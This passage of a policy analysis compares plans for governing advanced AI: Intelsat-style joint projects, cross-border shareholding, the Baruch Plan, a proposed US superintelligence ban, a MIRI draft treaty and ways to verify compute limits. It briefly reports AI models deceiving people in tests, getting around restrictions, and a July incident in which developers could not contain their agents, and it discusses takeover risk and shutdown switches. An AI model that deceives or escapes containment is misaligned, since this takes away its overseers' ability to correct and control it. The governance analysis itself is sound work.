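| Members | EU and neighbouring states, Britain, Switzerland and Canada | Any country, perhaps led by the US and China | The US and eight allies, then others | Anyone who buys shares |
| Funding | An estimated €30–35 billion | Member states, with no formula | Members, in proportion to their shares | Private and state investors |
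| Control | Member countries | No voting rule | Votes by share, with the US on 52% | Votes by share, under the host country's laws |
| Location | Europe | One secure site in a neutral country, such as Singapore | Half the computing power in the US, half in other founding countries | Mainly the host country, with some data centres abroad |
| Benefits | AI for European science and business | Shared fairly among members | Profits, chips and access to AI | Profits for shareholders, and taxes |
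| Outsiders | Free to continue | No advanced training, and no AI chips | Rewards for stopping, or exclusion from AI trade | Free to continue, but invited to invest |

### How Intelsat shared control

The United States could have built a satellite network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the US wanted partners mainly to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War, and to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly that served only rich countries. In 1964, the US signed an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. COMSAT, a private company created by Congress for this purpose, ran the network.

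Members' votes depended on how much they were expected to use the satellites, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with about 60% of the votes. The founders gave up votes in proportion to their shares to make room for new members, who could receive no more than 17% in total, so the American share could never fall below 50.5%.

| Decision | Votes required | Who could decide |
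|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matters | A majority | The US alone |
| Fourteen important matters | The US plus 12.5% | The US with at least some of Europe, since Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% together |
| Some of the fourteen, including budgets and launches, after 60 days without agreement | The US plus 8.5% | The US with Canada, Australia and Japan |

Europe could therefore delay a launch for 60 days but could not block it if the other three allies sided with the Americans. In exchange for accepting this, members got satellite service, a return on their investment, free access to the inventions and technical data, and a promise to renegotiate. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, the American vote could not exceed 40%, and COMSAT had to hand over management of the system.

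Forethought thinks an AGI project could work the same way, with allies having real influence over a few decisions and the United States making the rest. The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that stop training frontier models, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

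The nine founders would have 67% between them, just enough to pass a major decision if they all agreed. But companies' shares carry no votes, which could weaken this check. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of the 77 percentage points that carry votes. That is 67.5%, more than two-thirds, so it would need only the consent of five other founders.

Intelsat's promise to renegotiate is also harder to copy in an AGI project. Forethought proposes that members agree on permanent terms within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. European countries could trust a similar promise about satellites because the United States would still need those countries later. If AGI gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage, its partners might have no way to make it keep the promise.

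The proposal includes two safeguards against this. Each founder's leader would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. The project would also encrypt its model weights and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. Forethought proposes this second safeguard only "if technically feasible". A model has to be decrypted to run, so the chips would have to prevent whoever controls the data centre from copying it.

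### Selling shares to rivals

Bostrom thinks people who own part of an AGI company are less likely to support seizing or sabotaging it. Foreign governments, including America's rivals, could buy shares up to a limit of perhaps 20% per country. The American government would still regulate the company but would promise not to nationalise it or force foreigners to sell. If it broke that promise, other countries could shut down the data centres. For example, nine countries might each have a key, and the computers would run only while at least four kept sending approval. Stopping them would then take six countries acting together.

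Bostrom also argues that this would be fairer than an American national project. He compares the two with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90–0.92 for share ownership worldwide. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96, because 95.8% of the world's people would own none of it.

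We can infer little about control from this comparison, because Bostrom allows for several classes of shares. In his illustration, a class A share has one vote and a class C share, which might go to founders, has 1,000. If 1% of the shares were class C and the rest were class A, the class C holders would have about 91% of the votes, so investors around the world could own nearly the whole company and have little say in what it builds.

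One big practical advantage of the model is that much of it already exists. Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 brought the industry closer to it. But Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests why foreign investors might doubt an American promise to leave such companies alone. Bostrom accepts that at present the chance to buy shares wouldn't persuade America's rivals to abandon their own projects, though it might make those projects less urgent.

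### The Baruch Plan

After the Second World War the American government proposed an international monopoly on dangerous nuclear technology. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 recommended that an international authority control uranium and thorium from the mine onwards. The report's drafters unanimously rejected a system that relied on inspections alone, according to *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024). They expected endless disputes if inspectors had to tell acceptable nuclear work from unacceptable work, whereas under a monopoly any dangerous nuclear work outside the authority would be a violation.

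Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June. He wanted violators punished swiftly, with no great power able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first, and refused to give up its veto or let foreigners run its nuclear industry. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

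The dispute over who should disarm first would return with AI. An American government would want to keep its best models until it was sure that China had stopped, and China would be reluctant to stop while America still had them. Forethought's plan would also leave China unable to block major decisions, since it could join later but buy at most 23% of the project. China would have to give up its own frontier models for a project that the United States and its allies could run without its consent. The Soviet Union had a similar concern in 1946, when it expected to face a hostile majority.

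The Soviet Union also believed, correctly, that it could catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that President Truman insisted the Soviets would "never" build a bomb, although the physicist Robert Oppenheimer told him otherwise. China is probably much closer to the frontier in AI than the Soviet Union was to a bomb in 1946, so it has even less reason to accept a junior position.

Two differences from the nuclear case make an international AI monopoly more plausible. An AI that nobody can control would endanger the country that built it, so even the leading country has a selfish reason to want limits. The supply of advanced chips also depends on a few companies, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think that AI development, unlike nuclear technology, may concentrate in a few hands. But many historians believe Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the terms. If so, no better offer would have saved the Baruch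 Plan, and an equally determined government today could defeat an AI monopoly in the same way.

### Nonproliferation, verified limits or monopoly

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare monopoly with two other ways for states to govern powerful AI. In the first, which resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a few powers keep the technology and agree on how to use it, and the rest give it up in return for some of its benefits. The researchers consider this the most feasible option because it has the strongest precedent and requires little inspection of the great powers.

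The members of the club can still race one another, which is a serious weakness of this arrangement. The nuclear version became fairly stable once each superpower could survive an attack and strike back, since extra warheads then added little. If each improvement in AI keeps bringing a large advantage, the members will go on cutting safety work to get it.

Verified limits would bind the great powers too, with inspectors checking that nobody trains models above an agreed size. Emery-Xu and colleagues looked at arms-control treaties back to 1868 and found no clear case of major powers limiting the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The ban on biological weapons, for instance, came when the great powers already had nuclear weapons.

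Giving the joint project a monopoly could require less intrusive inspection than verifying limits on AI development, because inspectors would only have to find out whether anyone else had the necessary computing power, not what they were doing with it. But whoever captured the institution might dominate the world. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest putting its data centres where any major power could destroy them. The threat of sabotage would then help protect against capture, though one government could end the project for everyone.

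They conclude that it is too early to choose among the three approaches, and recommend work that would help with all of them, such as developing ways to track advanced chips.

### What other countries can do

Countries without frontier AI developers can try to create their own or bargain with countries that have them. European plans have mostly been for shared research and computing. In February 2025 the European Commission promised €20 billion of EU money as part of a €200 billion AI investment plan, according to Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025). Kimmo Koski, who runs Finland's national computing centre, replied that Europe should first make better use of its existing shared supercomputers.

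The Commission also announced RAISE, a research council for AI in science. The Centre for Future Generations thought RAISE could become the research arm of a CERN for AI if the Commission designed it well. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of CERN and calls for a single pan-European research centre.

Pataki and Reddel, of the Centre for Future Generations, put the cost of a European CERN for AI at €30–35 billion. That is about a twentieth of what four American companies planned to invest in 2026 alone. This sum could fund useful research and make Europe somewhat less dependent on foreign suppliers, but it would probably not be enough to compete at the frontier.

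Bargaining may offer more, because the United States needs its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. Forethought suggests that middle powers form a coalition before they approach Washington. They could offer money, researchers and secure supplies, and threaten to withhold machines, close their markets or start a rival AGI project, an "Airbus for AGI". European countries also negotiated over Intelsat as a bloc, but they realised they couldn't build a rival system and took the best terms they could get.

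Some of these threats would take effect much sooner than others. If the Netherlands stopped exporting new machines, factories could keep making chips with the ones they had, so a country that expected transformative AI within two years might accept the loss. Taiwan could do harm much sooner by withholding finished chips, but it depends on American protection, and Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. The United States could also retaliate, since chipmakers everywhere rely on American design software. Middle powers are more likely to succeed by making modest demands, such as a veto over a few decisions, than by trying to stop an American project.

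### What short timelines do to these plans

Intelsat was fast for an international organisation, but two years passed between the American law that launched it and the interim agreement, and its satellites took another five to cover the world. If governments began work on an AGI project in January 2027 and matched that pace, they would sign in early 2029, more than a year after Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher. MAGIC would take longer because it needs nearly every country with advanced chips to agree. Hausenloy and colleagues don't consider whether governments would accept it. Forethought therefore suggests working out the details now, in case a crisis suddenly makes leaders willing to sign.

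Espionage gets harder to prevent as more countries join. Bostrom doubts that a project with staff from many countries, some perhaps under diplomatic protection, could keep its methods secret. Hausenloy and colleagues propose isolated computers, strict background checks and separate teams that know little of one another's work. They cite the Manhattan Project as proof that a large organisation can keep a secret, but Soviet spies penetrated it. Partly to limit espionage, Forethought proposes starting with a small group of nine countries, five of which already share intelligence.

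However, a small group leaves out the rival that matters most. Forethought wants the project to pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to get far enough ahead that it can slow down at the most dangerous moments, and accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. A government in Beijing that declined to join would see the project as an American crash programme with allied money, and would have the same reasons to hurry or attack. Forethought still tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, mainly because it would prevent one country from controlling superintelligence.

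A joint project that doesn't ban rival projects can also become one more competitor, which usually increases the danger in the *Racing to the Precipice* model. A European project with €35 billion would probably be too far behind to put pressure on the leader, but that would also leave Europe with little influence over AGI. If European countries instead put their chips and researchers into the leading American project, they would not add a competitor, but they would have to rely on the United States to keep sharing control after it had what it needed from them.

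## Halting development by law and treaty

Under a halt, governments would forbid anyone to train more capable AI, through domestic law and international treaty, until people knew how to control it. This would end the race without requiring rivals to build anything together. Barnett and Scher call this "Off Switch and Halt" and prefer it to their other scenarios. A bill to impose a halt was introduced in Congress in September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Senator Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

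### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September (S. 5493), and Representative Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it in the House the next day (H.R. 10538), according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and temporarily pause work on the most advanced AI below that level.

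The bill contains two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers any system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Most researchers set a higher bar, usually meaning AI far beyond the best experts. What the definition covers also depends heavily on which people the system has to outperform, since a model might already outdo the average adult on most written tests but take years to outdo the best specialist in every field.

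The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had first proposed broader wording. Their early September summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* included AI that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so, which would have covered most definitions of AGI. The first definition in the bill they introduced three weeks later excludes systems that only equal people.

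The other definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that ability directly, so a court would have to rely on simulations and partial evidence. The developer would dispute what they showed.

According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which are the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Researchers have already observed existing models deceiving people in tests. If the new department interpreted this provision strictly, the ban might affect current products long before anyone built a superintelligence.

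The pause would apply to "advanced" systems, those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The head of the department would adjust this threshold every year. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they hadn't yet released. Read literally, the ban would also stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a dangerous fault.

The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules. This could take a long time. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002 and it opened the following March, but it mostly combined 22 existing agencies. An AI department would have far less to build on. A president could also shorten the pause by hiring quickly and writing weak rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

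After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. A board of scientists would advise the department, which would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Sanders and Casar compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also want a "corporate death penalty", which normally means the state dissolves the company.

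Other bills would let the government restrain AI developers without requiring it to stop them all. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the bipartisan Frontier Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a working way to shut down their systems. A 2025 bill from Republican Senator Josh Hawley would make developers of the largest models submit to testing by the Energy Department or pay at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times that of the Sanders bill.

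Employees of several AI companies, including a member of OpenAI's safety staff, have endorsed the ban, but the Associated Press considered it unlikely to pass in a report published as Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Both versions are still in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Even with their new majorities, Democrats will need Republican votes to pass the ban, but Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, still wants the party to start with it. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a similar private member's bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. Such bills very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes.

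### A draft treaty

An American law can't stop a Chinese company, so the Sanders bill would make it American policy to seek agreements that prevent superintelligence everywhere, using allies and export controls. The bill leaves the content of those agreements to diplomats. Casar compares the task to reaching Cold War agreements, according to Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*.

The most detailed draft agreement comes from MIRI's technical governance team. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would keep using today's AI but stop making it more capable until they could do so safely.

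| | Sanders–Casar bill | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| New training | Pause at 10²⁵ operations or more | Ban above 10²⁴, and monitoring from 10²² |
| Further training of existing models | Pause for any model above the threshold | Ban above 10²³ operations |
| Chips | Export controls | Any cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s must be in a declared, monitored site |
| Research | Halt to AI that can develop new AI | Ban on research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect |
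| Penalties | Prison, bans from the industry, dissolution of companies | Sanctions, and force as a last resort |
| When it ends | Pause ends once the department has staff and rules, but the ban is permanent | When members judge that development can resume safely |

The ban on research is the most unusual part of the treaty, because arms-control treaties mostly limit objects. This one would forbid scientists to work on some ideas, including more efficient ways to train models. Scher and colleagues would enforce the ban with national laws and several kinds of checks, because satellites cannot detect research on algorithms.

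### What 10²⁵ operations means

An H100 can theoretically do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common number format. At 40% of that speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴, the time one chip needs to reach the bill's threshold is

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

or about 790 years. Ten thousand chips working together would need about 29 days. A less precise number format would halve both times.

The bill's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, half the estimated 2 × 10²⁵ that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The bill would therefore cover every model at today's frontier and many well behind it. Casar says his bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. This is consistent with the bill's treatment of most specialised scientific models, which fall below the threshold. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold but right at the limit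 in the MIRI draft.

The same arithmetic explains why the MIRI draft regulates such small clusters. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so anyone who stayed below the declaration limit would need at least that long to break the training limit, unless they secretly linked several clusters.

### How inspectors could check

The first step is to count the chips as factories make them. Advanced AI chips are unusually easy to count because few companies can make them. Most come from TSMC's factories, and three companies make nearly all of the fast memory that the chips need. Inspectors at these factories could record each chip's serial number and follow it to its buyer. They would also need access to Chinese chip factories, which Beijing has never offered. That access matters more as China makes more of its own chips.

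The second step covers chips that companies have already sold. Owners would declare them and move the larger clusters to registered sites. Inspectors would compare these declarations with sales records, electricity use and satellite images of cooling equipment. A data centre with 100,000 chips draws well over 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide.

Inspectors would then visit and check a random sample of the declared racks, which is enough to catch large lies. If 5% of the declared racks were empty, a random check of 60 would find at least one empty rack about 95% of the time.

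Checking what the chips are doing is harder, since the same data centre can train a new model or answer customers' questions. A training run keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks and sends enormous amounts of data between them, so inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips or measure the traffic. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a more exact method, in which chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training and the developer would give inspectors a record of the whole run. Inspectors could repeat a short part of the run to check that it led from one snapshot to the next. If it did, and the record accounted for all the time the chips had been running, the chips would have had no time for a secret run.

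Such checks could also expose a company's methods or a military's plans. The two countries might have to build the inspection equipment together, so that each could trust it to reveal violations and nothing else. Engineers have not yet shown that such equipment works in a large data centre whose owner is trying to cheat.

A cruder halt, in which both countries switched off their largest data centres, would be much easier to verify, because each could see from the power lines and the drop in heat that the other had complied. But the shutdown would cut off hundreds of millions of people who use AI every day, so governments would probably do it only in an emergency.

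### What could escape

Chip counts would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose the world has the equivalent of 20 million H100s and inspectors account for 99.9% of them. If one smuggler had gathered the missing 20,000 in one place, they could reach the bill's threshold in about two weeks. They would take about 19 months to match the largest training run at the time of Berg and Ho's 2025 estimates (around 4 × 10²⁶ operations).

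That delay would give inspectors time to find the site. If they had a 5% chance of finding it each month, through a defector or an unusual electricity bill, they would catch the smuggler within 19 months about 62% of the time. With a 10% chance each month, they would succeed about 86% of the time. A treaty could therefore be fairly good at stopping a secret project from overtaking the frontier, even if it were poor at catching every run above the legal limit.

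Violators could also divide training among many small sites. Each site would train separately and only occasionally exchange updates with the others over the internet. This is less efficient than training in one building, but researchers have made it much more practical. Distributed training is one reason the MIRI draft would ban research that makes verification harder.

Better algorithms are the most serious problem for a compute limit. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If this continued, a limit of 10²⁵ operations would allow more capable models each year. The table shows how far a regulator would have to lower the limit to keep the permitted capability the same.

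| Years from now | Equivalent limit, in operations | H100s that could reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 790 |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 280 |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 100 |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10²³ | 35 |

Within three years, inspectors would be looking for 35 chips instead of 790. The bill allows for a yearly adjustment, but 35 chips would be hard to find whatever the adjustment. A halt would probably slow algorithmic progress too, because researchers need large experiments to find out which ideas work at scale. But nobody knows by how much, and AI systems that do research could speed it up. A halt based on compute would therefore work for a limited number of years, which restrictions on research might extend. Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that further advances could make it less effective.

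### The case for stopping

The sponsors' press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, says that AI models have learned to get around restrictions and hack into computers, to create new viruses, and to automate research into smarter AI. Sanders concludes that if the heads of AI companies admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. The July intrusion and the voluntary pauses that followed give him some support, because the companies themselves decided they had to stop parts of their work. The incidents show that developers can't reliably contain the agents they already have, but not that a superintelligence would try to disempower humanity.

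Another argument for a halt is that governments can reverse it, while losing control of a superintelligence may be permanent. If a halt proves unnecessary, governments can lift it, and people will have lost some years of progress. Unlike a plan to slow down at the last moment, a halt also doesn't require an accurate forecast of when control would be lost.

A halt is useful only if people use the time. The MIRI draft bans work that would make AI more capable, so safety researchers would have to study models at roughly today's level, and some methods that work on those models may fail on stronger ones. Chips could also accumulate during a halt, so when it ended, developers might train much larger models almost immediately, without first learning from the sizes in between. Regulators could avoid this by raising the limit gradually, if they could resist pressure to lift it all at once.

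### If the other side keeps going

Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He has replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't address China.

An indefinite pause could use up the American lead before the department had hired its staff. Chinese developers might slow down too, as Mowshowitz expects, but they could still take the lead once they caught up. The bill's link to export controls helps somewhat more, as long as transformative AI arrives before China can make enough chips of its own.

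Congress could fix this weakness by passing the pause now and having it take effect when China accepts equivalent limits that inspectors can check. American negotiators would then have something definite to offer, and Chinese leaders would know that the United States would pause if they accepted. The drawback is that development would continue if China refused. People who think an American superintelligence would be just as uncontrollable as a Chinese one will see little point in waiting for Beijing, but a conditional pause is the only kind acceptable to those who think the danger depends mainly on who builds it.

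Even some sympathetic groups want something narrower. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach", and separately urged Trump and Xi to reach an enforceable, verifiable deal. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Such inspections would be useful for almost any later agreement, including a halt.

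### What a delay would cost

AI more capable than today's might cure diseases, and some people would die if a halt delayed it. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths as soon as it arrived, a five-year halt would result in 30 million more deaths, about 0.4% of everyone alive. On these numbers, the halt saves more lives than it loses if it reduces the chance of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent half of all deaths, that threshold rises to about 1.8 points.

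This calculation leaves out future generations, which would favour the halt, and any benefits of AI other than fewer deaths, which would count against it. It still shows that the two sides disagree about the size of the risk. A halt that did even a little good would be worthwhile to someone who shares Christiano's estimate of a roughly 50% chance of takeover under careless development, but no halt would be worthwhile to someone who puts the danger at one in ten thousand.

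### When enforcement means force

A treaty also has to deal with countries that never sign it. Scher and colleagues would cut them off from advanced chips and let members act against a state heading for superintelligence, starting with pressure and sanctions. At the extreme, members could sabotage or destroy its data centres. Such attacks have the same dangers as deterrence by sabotage, especially if the outsider has nuclear weapons.

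A treaty would reduce some of these dangers. Its limits would be public and specific, inspections would give a suspected state the chance to prove its innocence, and many states would decide together rather than one acting alone on uncertain intelligence. If the United States and China both joined, few states outside the treaty could build enough data centres to matter. But if either violated it, the other members could do little in response without risking a major war. The treaty would therefore depend on each of the two continuing to believe that it was safer inside, and the Baruch Plan failed partly because the Soviet Union never believed this.

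The domestic law would also rely on force, since police would enforce it. A department that could close a company, imprison its engineers and order the destruction of its models would have a great deal of power over a technology that governments also want to use. The sponsors' summary doesn't mention the armed forces or intelligence agencies. If the ban didn't bind them, the government could become the only organisation in the country able to build the AI it had banned.

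### Where the public and the two governments stand

Surveys have found wide support for caution, though the wording matters. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It reported that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. About 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. The 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superhuman AI after enough testing, and it can't show how many would still support a halt if China kept developing the technology.

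Americans have not yet voted on whether to halt AI development, and a vote would be stronger evidence of their views than surveys are. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, attributes November's local measures against data centres mainly to concerns about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, and warns against treating them as votes on AI research. The measures do show that opposition to the industry can win elections, which politicians may find more persuasive than an argument about extinction.

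The Trump administration opposes a halt. When the heads of the leading companies called for a slower pace in September, the president asked on social media when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". A week later he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said Congress could not rush AI legislation.

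China's leaders speak more warmly of international rules, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. But Beijing has not publicly endorsed a pause or a limit on training, and its plans call for putting AI into almost every part of the economy by 2030. Xi's wish to keep AI "always under human control" is compatible with a treaty against superintelligence, but equally compatible with an unrestricted race if he believes Chinese engineers can control what they build. Neither government has offered to let the other count its chips, which any verified halt would first require.
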